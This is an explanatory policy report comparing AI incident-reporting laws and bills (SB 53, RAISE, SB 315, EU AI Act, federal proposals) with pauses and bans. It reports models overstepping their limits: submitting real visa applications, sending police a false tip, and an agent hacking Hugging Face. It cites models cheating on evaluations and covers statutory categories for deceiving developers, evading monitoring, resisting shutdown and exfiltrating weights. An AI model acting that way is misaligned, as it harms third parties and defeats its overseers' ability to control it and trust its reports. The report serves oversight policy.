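# Mandatory incident and catastrophic-risk reporting for frontier AI developers as an alternative to bans

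## What is a reporting duty, and how does it differ from a ban?

A reporting duty requires a company to tell a public authority about certain events or risks, while a ban forbids it to build or sell certain products. Governments have long used both to regulate dangerous industries. Airlines, for example, must report near-collisions, and most countries forbid making nerve gas. In 2026, members of the US Congress proposed both measures for the companies that train the most capable AI models.

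A reporting duty and a ban differ in who has to act. A company under a reporting duty may carry on until someone with the authority to stop it decides to, perhaps because of what the company has disclosed. If the technology is banned, the company may not start until those who want the technology persuade a legislature to change the law.

### Frontier developers and what outsiders can see

A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. Statutes usually define these developers by the computing power used in training, and some add a revenue test. California's SB 53 sets the threshold at more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations and reserves its heaviest duties for developers with yearly revenue above $500 million (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). A bipartisan draft in Congress used the same revenue figure in June 2026. *Unpacking the Great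 American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026) lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI among the firms the draft would cover.

Much of what could go wrong at frontier AI developers happens out of public view. They test models before release, use some of them internally, and hold the logs needed to reconstruct what a model did. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, by Kolt and Brass, starts from the premise that developers have the safety information governments need to write suitable rules.

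In October 2026, Anthropic disclosed two incidents involving its models. One model had been told to fill in a practice copy of a government form. When the practice copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted 20 incomplete visa applications there in May and August. The department processed none of them and said that its systems were never compromised. Another model sent the Philadelphia police a false tip in July. According to *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026), Anthropic detected the tip in late September, and the police heard about it in early October. In both cases, a public body already had the model's submission on its systems, and the developer provided the explanation.

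Victims, users and employees can raise the alarm too, and SB 53 gives the public a way to file reports. But a company that finds a problem before anyone else does may have commercial reasons to keep quiet. An analysis for the California State Assembly quotes a June 2024 open letter in which current and former OpenAI employees complained of companies' "weak obligations" to share what they know about AI's risks. In SB 53, passed in 2025, California's lawmakers found that the major developers already published safety frameworks voluntarily, but that not all developers reported consistently or fully enough to protect the public.

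### Incident reports and risk reports

In an incident report, a developer notifies an authority that a specified event has happened and gives the date, a short description and the reason the event qualifies. In a risk report, the developer sets out which catastrophic harms a model could contribute to, how it assessed them and which safeguards it relies on, whether or not anything has yet gone wrong. Laws define "catastrophic" differently, and in SB 53 it means, roughly, a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage to property.

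SB 53 requires both incident reports and risk reports. A developer must notify the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering a "critical safety incident", and must tell a suitable authority within 24 hours if the incident puts lives in imminent danger. A large developer must also publish a summary of its catastrophic-risk assessments by the time it releases a new model, and regularly send the Office summaries of the risks from models it uses internally. A risk report can arrive before anyone gets hurt, but it relies on the developer's own forecast, which may be mistaken or flattering, while an incident report has the advantage of being based on something that happened.

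Experts have not agreed on what counts as an incident. According to *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026), most official definitions, including those of the OECD and the EU's AI Act, require actual harm, while broader ones also include events that could have caused harm but did not. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) uses a broad definition that counts these near misses as incidents.

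US federal guidance of October 2026 introduced a further category, the control incident. In a control incident, an AI agent (a model that carries out tasks by itself with software tools) takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise its operator's limits or human oversight. It counts even if it affects nobody outside the company. If an attacker has tricked the agent into misbehaving, the guidance does not treat the attacker's instructions as the primary cause of a control incident. Hoefer thinks the visa applications look a lot like what the definition describes, since nobody had hacked the model or told it to go near the real form.

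Incident reporting also differs from information sharing and incident response. The Frontier Model Forum (2026), an industry body, warns that people often use the three terms interchangeably, and that mechanisms which blur them tend to serve none of the purposes well. Warning another developer about a newly found weakness is useful, but it does not notify the state, and notifying the state does not limit the damage.

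### The range of measures, from disclosure to ban

To compare the options, suppose that a large developer has trained a model called Larch and plans to release it in six weeks. Its testers build a sealed replica of a power company's network and tell Larch to break in. Within two days Larch finds a chain of previously unknown software flaws and takes control of the switches that route electricity to a city. The test harms nobody, and only the developer's staff know the result.

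Under *voluntary disclosure*, the developer decides whether to publish the result, brief an agency in private or say nothing. The Future of Life Institute (2025) describes one existing channel, an agreement among developers including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI to share, among other things, capabilities with the potential for large-scale harm. Larch would fit under this agreement, though it is unclear how much the companies use it. The state learns only what the developer chooses to tell it and has no power to stop anything.

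*Mandatory reporting* removes the developer's choice about whether to report, but only for matters the law covers. Larch did what its testers asked and caused no harm, so the result is neither a critical safety incident under SB 53 nor a control incident. It would probably have been a control incident if Larch had escaped the replica and taken over part of the real power company's network. California's risk report should summarize the result by release day, provided the developer's own assessment treats it as a catastrophic risk. A House bill of 25 June 2026 is more direct. PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026) describes it as a requirement to report models' dangerous capabilities as such. Under such a duty, the government would know about Larch and could punish a developer that failed to file, but the release would go ahead.

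A developer may also test its model poorly or understate a bad result. In an *independent audit*, outside specialists check the developer's records, repeat some of its tests and see whether the safeguards work as described. Larch's auditors might find that the filter meant to refuse hacking requests fails when a user rephrases them. If the state receives the audit, it gets a second opinion from people who did not build the model. It still has no power over the release unless the law attaches a consequence to a failed audit.

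A *safety review with power to block* provides that hold. Under a bill that Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced on 10 November 2026, the developer would have to give the National Security Agency access to Larch and information about its training and safety tests. The agency would have 30 days, with a possible 30-day extension, and the developer generally could not deploy Larch until it had carried out the agency's recommendations. Officials would then see the break-in and could hold the model back. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* notes that the developer may deploy anyway if the government misses its deadline. A check at release also does little about how the developer uses Larch internally in the meantime.

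A *pause* halts specified development until a set date or until certain conditions are met. The pause in the bill by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would bar developers from training, modifying or fine-tuning the covered systems, or deploying unreleased ones, until a new federal department had its staff and safety rules in place. Larch's developer could not release it, and a rival could not release a model that had passed every test, because a pause applies to a whole class of systems regardless of test results. If the pause had begun a year earlier, Larch would not exist, and nobody would have learned that a model of its size could do this.

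A *ban* has no end date. The same bill would ban artificial superintelligence, which The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* summarises in two parts: AI that outperforms people at thinking in most fields, and AI that could destroy humanity or strip it of power. If Larch is excellent at breaking into networks but ordinary at most other things, it probably falls outside this definition, and the developer could sell it unless another rule prevented it. The ban would cover developing a model that meets the definition, as well as releasing it, with prison as a possible penalty. By itself, however, a ban gives the state very little information about what companies are building.

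This order of strength is only rough. A two-month pause could cost a developer less than a review that its models kept failing.

### Combining the measures

Legislators can combine several of these measures in one law, and most of the serious proposals do. To enforce a ban, officials have to know who is conducting large training runs and be able to tell, through reports, inspections or tests, whether a model has crossed the ban's threshold. Senator-elect Abdul El-Sayed's framework accordingly pairs mandatory breach reporting with a ban on superintelligence. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026), the Sanders-Casar bill combines a permanent ban with a temporary pause and then a requirement for federal approval before any advanced system could go into use.

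A report changes nothing unless someone reads it and acts. Several bills short of a ban therefore add a stop power, the legal authority to suspend or restrict a model. Under the AI Kill Switch Act, developers would report covered incidents to the Department of Homeland Security within 15 days, and the department could then order a slowdown or shutdown. The FRONTIER Act combines incident reporting and audits with an emergency power. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend a developer's work after finding "an imminent catastrophic risk", as quoted in Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). If the Secretary made that finding about Larch, the test result would become grounds for keeping it off the market.

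Supporters of reporting and supporters of a ban disagree mainly about what companies may do while the reports come in. Supporters of reporting would let development continue and rely on someone to intervene when the evidence shows danger. Those who favor a ban doubt that anyone will intervene soon enough, or think that a late intervention could not fix the worst outcomes.

### How the choice reached Congress in 2026

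Congress had seen proposals of this kind before. In autumn 2025, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed a bill to make release conditional on government testing (Biometric Update, *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*). President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 instead set up a voluntary framework under which developers could give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners received it, and expressly ruled out mandatory licensing. But *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026) reports that in the same month the administration used export controls in a way that forced Anthropic to withdraw public access to some of its models. On 4 June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a 269-page draft bill that would put binding duties on large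 developers and displace some state law.

On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that an autonomous agent running on its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Two days later Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) presented the bill as following from the breach. The FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte and Trahan developed from their June draft, also came out in July.

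The argument for stopping altogether became prominent in September. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* gives the sequence. Sanders and Casar announced their plan on 3 September. On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower development, and the heads of several rival companies agreed. Trump replied on 14 September, calling the idea of AI taking over and destroying the world a "hoax". Sanders introduced the ban bill in the Senate on 23 September, and Casar followed in the House a day later. That month Trump and six technology executives signed a voluntary accord that relied largely on internal and external auditors. In October the White House's new Super Intelligence Force told developers to disclose incidents immediately, and three federal agencies published the voluntary guidance that defines control incidents.

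Democrats then won both chambers in the November elections. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) gives them majorities of at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. Representative Yassamin Ansari wanted a pause and a ban at the top of the party's agenda from the first day. *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026) reports that Lieu hoped to pass his shutdown bill before the old Congress ended, and that on 19 November Trahan released an outline of a revised FRONTIER Act that would let states keep stricter rules.

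As of 4 December 2026, Congress had not decided how to regulate frontier AI. The Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) listed federal safety standards, continuous independent evaluation, mandatory incident reporting and transparency rules as the leading proposals. Some lawmakers also wanted a kill switch, and Sanders was pressing for his ban. The article found no clear consensus on which of these could reach a final bill, and lawmakers had not agreed whether federal rules should displace state rules. Democrats were due to take control in January, but the president had objected to anything that might hold the industry back.

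## What must frontier developers report under laws now in force?

Four laws impose reporting duties on frontier developers, but only two applied on 4 December 2026. The European Union's AI Act has covered the most capable general-purpose models since August 2025, and California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois' SB 315 take effect on 1 January 2027. No US federal law requires AI companies to report dangerous incidents when they happen, as Random Lengths News' *Newsom Orders AI Oversight, Advances AI "Kill Switch"* (2026) noted in September.

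### California's SB 53

SB 53 requires every frontier developer to report incidents, whatever its revenue. The duty begins when a company starts training a model above the 10²⁶-operation threshold, and later fine-tuning counts toward the threshold. Revenue matters only for the heavier duties, such as publishing a safety framework. Summaries of risks from internal use are due every three months, unless the developer notifies the Office of Emergency Services in writing of another reasonable schedule.

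Developers have to report a "critical safety incident". The definition has four alternative parts, which lawyers call limbs, and any one of them is enough. They appear in California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) as follows:

- Someone gains access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them without authorization, and this "results in death or bodily injury". (Weights are the numbers that a model learns in training and that determine how it behaves.)
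- "Harm resulting from the materialization of a catastrophic risk".
- "Loss of control of a frontier model causing death or bodily injury".
- A model "uses deceptive techniques against the frontier developer to subvert the controls or monitoring" around it. This must happen outside a test designed to provoke such behavior, and "in a manner that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk".

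Under California's SB 53, developers must report theft of model weights or loss of control of a model only if somebody is hurt, though one injury is enough. If a thief copied the weights of the most capable model in California but had not yet harmed anyone with them, the developer would normally not have to report the theft under SB 53.

The catastrophic-risk category sets a much higher bar. Besides the threshold of more than 50 casualties or $1 billion of damage, the definition of catastrophic risk requires the model to do one of three things: give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; commit a cyberattack or an act such as murder, extortion or theft without meaningful human oversight; or evade the control of its developer or user. A fall in a company's share price does not count as damage. On the natural reading, this category applies only if the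 actual harm reaches the casualty or damage threshold.

Only SB 53's deception category applies when nobody has been harmed. The model has to deceive its developer, so a model that openly ignores a restriction may not qualify. The episode must also show a materially increased catastrophic risk. SB 53 defines neither "deceptive techniques" nor "materially increased", so the developer makes the first judgment about its own model. CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) correctly conveys that the reporting threshold is high, but it omits deception when it describes the law as covering only deaths, injuries and catastrophic risks that have materialized.

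A model can cause serious harm without its developer having to report it. Suppose that Larch, the imaginary model that broke into a replica power network, is released and then breaks into a real power company on its own initiative, cutting off a city's power for a day. The outage costs $200 million and injures nobody. The damage is well short of $1 billion, so the developer would have to report the attack only if Larch had also deceived the developer to get around its controls, in a way that showed materially increased catastrophic risk.

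The narrow definition followed a political fight over an earlier bill, SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. That bill would have required outside safety audits and a way to shut models down, and would have clarified developers' legal liability. Several of the largest developers fiercely opposed it. CalMatters describes SB 53, which Newsom signed a year later, as a compromise that required transparency instead of giving the state control.

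The developer must state in the report due within 15 days whether the incident involved internal use of the model, and may amend the report as it learns more. It can send the 24-hour warning of a danger to life to the police or another public safety agency. According to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*, developers and members of the public can file confidentially through a secure online portal. Cal OES must review what developers send, but SB 53 does not require it to investigate or reply.

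The public will not see individual reports, because SB 53 exempts incident reports, summaries of internal risks and whistleblowers' reports from California's Public Records Act. The Office and the state attorney general may pass incident reports and whistleblowers' reports to the Legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies, but must first consider the risks to trade secrets and security. Developers can redact the documents they publish, but must keep the full versions for five years and, as far as secrecy allows, describe what kind of material they removed and why.

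A large developer faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation if it fails to report an incident, makes a materially false statement about catastrophic risk, or breaks its own safety framework. Only the attorney general can sue for the penalty. $1 million is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company that has just passed the revenue threshold, and 0.005% for one with revenue of $20 billion. Smaller frontier developers must also report incidents, but the penalty clause covers only large ones, according to AGORA's copy of the act.

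Newsom began to reconsider the definition after the summer's cyberattacks by AI agents. On 18 September he signed State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), which directed state agencies to study several changes to SB 53. One would make a range of loss-of-control incidents reportable, including those that large developers had recently disclosed. Newsom's office published the resulting recommendations on 18 November with Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). Neither the order nor the recommendations amend SB 53.

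According to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*, the recommendations would widen incident reporting, shorten the deadline for reporting critical safety incidents from 15 days to 48 hours, and extend whistleblower protection to contractors and former employees. UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* notes that the recommendations need legislative approval. California's lawmakers could not introduce new bills until 7 December, so a developer that discovered an incident on 4 December still had 15 days to report it, and the original four categories of reportable incident still applied.

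### New York's RAISE Act

New York's RAISE Act became more like California's law on its way to enactment. The legislature passed it in June 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after negotiating changes with lawmakers. She signed the final version on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Davis Polk. That version has two tiers of duties, and the heavier tier applies only to large frontier developers.

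Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that the amendments replaced a definition of large developers based on computing power with the $500 million revenue test used in SB 53. They also cut the maximum penalties by nine-tenths, so a first violation can cost a developer up to $1 million instead of $10 million, and a later one up to $3 million instead of $30 million. A repeat violator could still pay three times as much per violation in New York as in California.

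New York kept a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, compared with California's 15 days, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. If a developer discovers an incident at noon on 1 March 2027 and it qualifies in both states, the developer should report it to New York by noon on 4 March but could report it to California as late as 16 March. New York would probably receive a rougher account because the developer would have less time to work out what happened.

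Otherwise, a New York report must contain the same information as a California one, according to a summary by IRMI, a risk and insurance publisher. Developers send it to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. They may redact sensitive material from the safety documents they publish. Only the attorney general can enforce the act, so a person harmed by a model cannot sue under it over the developer's failure to report.

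### Illinois' SB 315 and its annual audits

Illinois followed in July 2026 with SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* describes it as modeled in significant part on the California and New York laws. Its reporting deadlines combine those in the two laws. According to Carahsoft, a company that sells technology to governments, developers must report a critical safety incident to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general within 72 hours. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell the police or a public safety authority within 24 hours. The penalties match New York's.

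The main addition in Illinois's law is an annual audit. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) calls Illinois the first state to mandate independent third-party audits of frontier developers. From 1 January 2028, a developer with revenue above $500 million must hire an independent firm every year to check its compliance. Officials in California and New York who doubt a developer's safety documents have no routine outside check to consult. An Illinois auditor could find, for example, that a company had skipped a test promised in its published framework or had failed to report an incident that an engineer logged.

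Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* describes the requirement as a compliance audit. A developer could pass one by meeting a low standard in its own framework and still have a dangerous model. The developer also pays the auditor. Rif Saurous of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, told a California Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with the companies. California's November recommendations suggest that state officials could assign evaluations to auditors, so that companies would no longer choose their own.

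California has so far set rules for AI auditors but has not required any audits. On 9 September 2026, Newsom signed AB 1405, which requires AI auditors to register with the state, and SB 813, which creates a voluntary credential for specialist organizations. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* reports that auditors may not evaluate their own earlier work or have financial interests that would impair their objectivity. California must start registering auditors by 1 December 2027, a month before the Illinois audit duty begins.

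### The European Union's AI Act

The EU's law covers more models and more kinds of harm. Article 55 of the AI Act applies to providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model poses such a risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold, and the European Commission can designate other models. The Act has no revenue test. A company based in San Francisco has to comply if it puts its model on the European market.

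These providers must report serious incidents and possible corrective measures "without undue delay" to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, and where appropriate to national authorities. An incident is serious if it directly or indirectly leads to a death; serious harm to someone's health, property or the environment; a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; or a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights. One death is enough, even if the developer never lost control of the model. The definition does not cover a model that deceives its developer without causing any of these harms, so California's law is broader in that respect.

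The Act does not say how many days "undue delay" is. The safety and security chapter of the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, supplies the numbers. It sets separate deadlines for a first report, depending on the harm:

- two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack, the theft of model weights or a model copying its own weights out;
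- ten days for a death;
- fifteen days for serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of rules protecting fundamental rights.

The deadlines run from when the company becomes aware that its model was involved, and a reasonable suspicion that the model caused the harm is enough to require a report. The company must then send an update at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that. A company has longer to report a death than a power failure, possibly because infrastructure failures can spread quickly and other operators need the warning, while it may take longer to establish that a model contributed to someone's death.

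If Larch attacked a European power grid, its developer would probably have five days to report it as a serious cyberattack. The two-day deadline would apply only if the disruption were irreversible, and a one-day outage may not be. In either case, the developer would have to tell the AI Office about an attack that it might not have to report under California's law.

The Code is voluntary. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed it in 2025, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta declined to sign. A company that does not sign must still obey Article 55 and show the Commission that it has other adequate means of complying, but the Code's deadlines do not bind it.

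European officials must protect trade secrets and other confidential information in the reports they receive. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine a provider that breaks the rules up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with turnover of $20 billion, that is up to $600 million, compared with $1 million per violation in California. An amending law that entered into force in July 2026 postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems, according to *The National Law Review*, but the duties on general-purpose models already applied.

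The table compares the main terms of the four regimes.

| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act | Illinois: SB 315 | EU: AI Act and Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In effect | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027 | August 2025; fines from August 2026 |
| Who is covered | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations; heavier duties above $500 million revenue | Frontier developers; heavier duties above $500 million revenue | Developers of the most advanced models; audits above $500 million revenue | Providers of models with systemic risk, presumed above 10²⁵ operations |
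| Reportable event | Critical safety incident | Critical safety incident | Critical safety incident | Serious incident |
| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services | Office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and attorney general | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| Reporting clock | 15 days; 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | 72 hours | 72 hours; 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | "Without undue delay"; 2, 5, 10 or 15 days under the Code |
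| What stays secret | Incident reports, internal-risk summaries, whistleblower reports | Redacted parts of published documents | Employees' reports through confidential channels | Trade secrets and other confidential information |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation, large developers only | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
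| Independent compliance audit | Not required | Not required | Annual from 1 January 2028 | Not required by Article 55 |

### The federal position

The federal government has asked companies for much of this information but has not passed a law requiring them to provide it. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press described it as an agreement to "self-police". The companies accepted internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee to oversee the work. Trump called the accord "morally binding", NDTV Profit reported, but it is voluntary and the government cannot enforce it in court.

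In October, after Anthropic disclosed the visa applications, the White House's new Super Intelligence Force went further and said that developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models and move quickly to remedy any harm. However, an executive task force cannot fine a private company for failing to disclose an incident unless a statute gives it that power, and Congress has passed no reporting statute for frontier AI. A federal contract could impose these duties, but only on the company that signed it.

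Companies may still think it unwise to refuse. After the administration used export controls against Anthropic in June, a developer that ignored the Force could reasonably worry about what officials might do under other laws. That pressure depends on who is in office and how they feel about the company. It also gives a developer's lawyers little help in deciding whether an event counts as an incident or how many hours "immediately" allows.

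A few days after the demand, the Force held its first formal meeting and put Emil Michael, the Under Secretary of War for Research and Engineering, in charge of working out the details. According to Hoefer, Michael is to design a process for developers to flag breaches, hacks and other incidents to federal officials. His assignment binds government officials but creates no duty for companies, and the process will also be voluntary unless Congress or a contract gives it legal force. The day after the meeting, three agencies published their voluntary guidance on control incidents.

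Voluntary federal guidance could become binding under California law for developers that choose to follow it. SB 53 lets the Office of Emergency Services designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document as a substitute for the state's own incident-reporting rules. The federal standards must be substantially equivalent to California's or stricter, and the document must be intended to assess, detect or mitigate catastrophic risk. A developer that opts to follow the federal document instead of the state rules breaks California law if it then fails to comply. The October guidance would have to meet California's test before it could be designated.

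### Filings and enforcement so far

As of 4 December 2026, governments appear to have published no figures on incident reports, fines or other penalties under these laws. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in November over cyberattacks by its agents. According to CalMatters, the suit seeks to hold the company liable for the attacks themselves, so it is not evidence that the state is enforcing the duty to report.

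From 1 January 2027, California's Office of Emergency Services must start sending the Legislature and the governor an annual report on the critical safety incidents it has reviewed, and the attorney general must start a similar annual report on whistleblowers' disclosures. By that date, the state's Department of Technology must also recommend whether to update the definitions of a frontier model and a frontier developer. Congress may ask for figures too. Lau and colleagues report that Democrats and outside groups have signaled that they want oversight of how AI companies disclose safety incidents.

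The Office's summary may not reveal much. The Office must anonymize and aggregate the information, and so few companies train models of this size that it may have to omit most details to avoid identifying them. If the summary includes only a few incidents, readers will not know whether little went wrong, most events fell outside the four categories of reportable incident, or developers failed to report.

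## Which events should have to be reported, and how fast?

SB 53 may bring California few reports because it covers few events. A legislator who wants more has to decide which events should trigger a report, which models to cover, how long developers may take to report and who should read what they submit. Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, proposed answers in the AI Incident Reporting Act, which he introduced on 25 June 2026, a month before he joined Ted Lieu on the AI Kill Switch Act. LegiScan's *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026) lists Moran as the only sponsor and shows that the House referred the bill to its Committee on Energy and Commerce.

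### What Moran's bill would require

A developer would have seven days to tell the Secretary of Commerce about "reportable activity". The bill's text, in U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), sets out seven categories:

- behavior showing that a model is trying to evade human oversight, deceive its operators or evaluators, get around safeguards, resist shutdown or gain unauthorized access;
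- theft of model weights, unauthorized access to them, an attempted theft with a credible prospect of success, or signs that a model outside a test environment is trying to copy its own weights out;
- capabilities that could materially help someone attack important software or critical infrastructure, at a level that could seriously endanger national security or public safety;
- evidence that a model can, unprompted, materially speed up or automate AI research, if the developer knows or reasonably believes that this could have serious implications for security or safety;
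- capabilities that could materially help people acquire or use chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons;
- a near miss, in which one of these events was reasonably likely and would have posed a serious risk, but something other than the developer's safeguards prevented it;
- any other capability or incident that Commerce adds by regulation.

Developers must report all of these even if nobody gets hurt. Larch, the imaginary model that took over a replica power network, would fall under the cyber category. If Commerce had already brought Larch under the law, the developer would have to report the result within a week, about five weeks before the planned release.

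Commerce would then have 48 hours to inform ten congressional leaders and committee chairs, but only if the report involved an imminent or ongoing risk of serious harm. *Rep. Moran Introduces AI Incident Reporting Act*, from Rep. Nathaniel Moran's office, describes the 48-hour notice as also covering evidence that a model can improve itself, but the bill's text does not go that far. Larch broke into a sealed replica, so Congress would probably not hear about the break-in within 48 hours. Commerce would have 30 days to pass on any supplemental report, but the bill sets no deadline for passing on a non-urgent first report.

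### Harm, behavior or capability as the trigger

Harm is a clear trigger for reporting because companies and courts can usually tell whether someone has died or a power station has shut down. But the authorities often know about such events already. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, argue that the government would learn little new from a law limited to massive damage or loss of life. They propose that developers report whatever is most likely to change officials' understanding of the risks, such as unexpected behavior, advanced capabilities in biology or hacking, and security failures. The July version of the FRONTIER Act partly fits this proposal, since three of its four triggers required no harm, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*.

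A law can give earlier warning by covering dangerous behavior, but behavior is harder to define. The behavior category in Moran's bill has no severity threshold. Arnold and Llerena cite a finding by METR, the nonprofit evaluator, that models "routinely attempted to cheat" on its hardest tasks. If a developer saw a model deceive its testers this way, the bill would seem to require a report every time, however trivial the task.

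The bill excludes behavior that arises solely in a test designed to provoke it, provided that the model is not in production use and the behavior does not indicate what the model would do in deployment. The exclusion would not cover cheating on a test of programming skill, because such a test is not designed to provoke cheating. If testers pushed Larch to resist being shut down, and it did, the developer would have to judge whether Larch would do the same in deployment, and a developer that wanted to avoid filing a report would have a reason to decide that it would not.

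Developers can report capabilities earlier still, but only if someone tests for them. A developer that never tests whether Larch can attack a power network has nothing to report. Arnold and Llerena warn that companies have an incentive to skip a risk assessment, or do it badly, if their duty to report depends on it and the law sets no minimum standard for it. A capability trigger therefore works best alongside a duty to test.

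*AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) proposes a reporting trigger that doesn't require defining deception or loss of control. Before releasing a model, a developer would write a "national security case" for it, and any event that weakened a claim in the case would count as an incident. Suppose Larch's developer claimed that its filter refused all requests to attack a power network. If a user found wording that got past the filter, the developer would have to report it, even if the user did nothing with the answer. The proposal relies on developers to make specific claims, because events can't easily weaken a vague one. It also does little about internal use before release, because the developer may not have written the case yet.

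### Which models the duty covers

Moran's bill would require Commerce, within 180 days of enactment, to set thresholds for coverage, based on capability or other criteria, and designate the models and developers that meet them. Commerce would consult developers and outside experts, and give particular weight to whether a model could do the things the bill makes reportable.

A capability threshold can reflect how dangerous a model is more closely than California's computing threshold. It could include a model that is very good at hacking but took little computing power to train, and leave out one that took a lot but is not very good at hacking. But a company knows how much computing power it plans to use before training starts, whereas it has to test a model to find out what the model can do.

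If Commerce designated models one at a time, developers would not have to report on a newly trained model until officials had heard of it and designated it. Commerce could avoid this gap by designating a class of models in advance, such as all models that score above a set mark on a standard hacking test.

Once Commerce has designated a model, the bill's duty applies whether or not the developer has released it. Arnold and Llerena consider this coverage increasingly important because developers are likely to be the first and most sophisticated users of their own models. Developers may also run unreleased models with fewer safeguards, especially when testing their most dangerous capabilities.

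Arnold and Llerena also want regulators to be able to adjust the list of reportable events, since some kinds of event will matter less once people understand them well. Moran's bill would let Commerce add new events by regulation, but not remove the six categories written into the bill.

### Control incidents

The federal guidance of 16 October 2026 is narrower and covers what an AI agent does without being told to. The National Security Agency (NSA), the federal cybersecurity agency CISA and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) wrote it. According to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*, they use "super intelligence", or SI, instead of AI because of an executive order on official terminology.

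Under NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), an agent's significant uninstructed actions can count as a control incident even if the operator's limits were only implicit. Examples include moving machinery without authorization, contacting outsiders, exploiting a mistake in a system's settings and making unauthorized payments.

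The agencies exclude attacks because they define a cybersecurity incident by its target, which is a computer system or its information, and a control incident by its source, which is the AI system. If an agent obeys hidden text on a web page telling it to send out its user's passwords, the guidance treats that as an instructed action. An agent that breaks into another company's network on its own initiative causes both kinds of incident.

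The distinction helps investigators decide where to look. If an attacker hijacked the agent, they need to find out how the attacker got in. If nobody directed it, they need to examine how the developer trained, instructed and confined it.

The distinction is less helpful to the owner of a damaged system. In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, a co-founder of the security company Mitiga calls the exclusion a blind spot. The exclusion could also delay reports if Congress copied it into a mandatory law without a separate category for hijacked agents, because a developer may need weeks to rule out an attacker. Moran's behavior category does not depend on the cause, so the developer would report what the model did and name any suspected attacker.

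### Near misses and small events

The agencies define a near miss as an occurrence that did not become a control incident but presented a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of one. Moran's near-miss category covers more kinds of danger, including weapons and stolen weights, but generally only when the developer avoided the danger by luck. If a developer left Larch's weights on an open server for a weekend and nobody found them, it would probably have to report the lapse. If its own alarm had closed the server within a minute, it would not have to report a near miss, because its safeguards would have worked.

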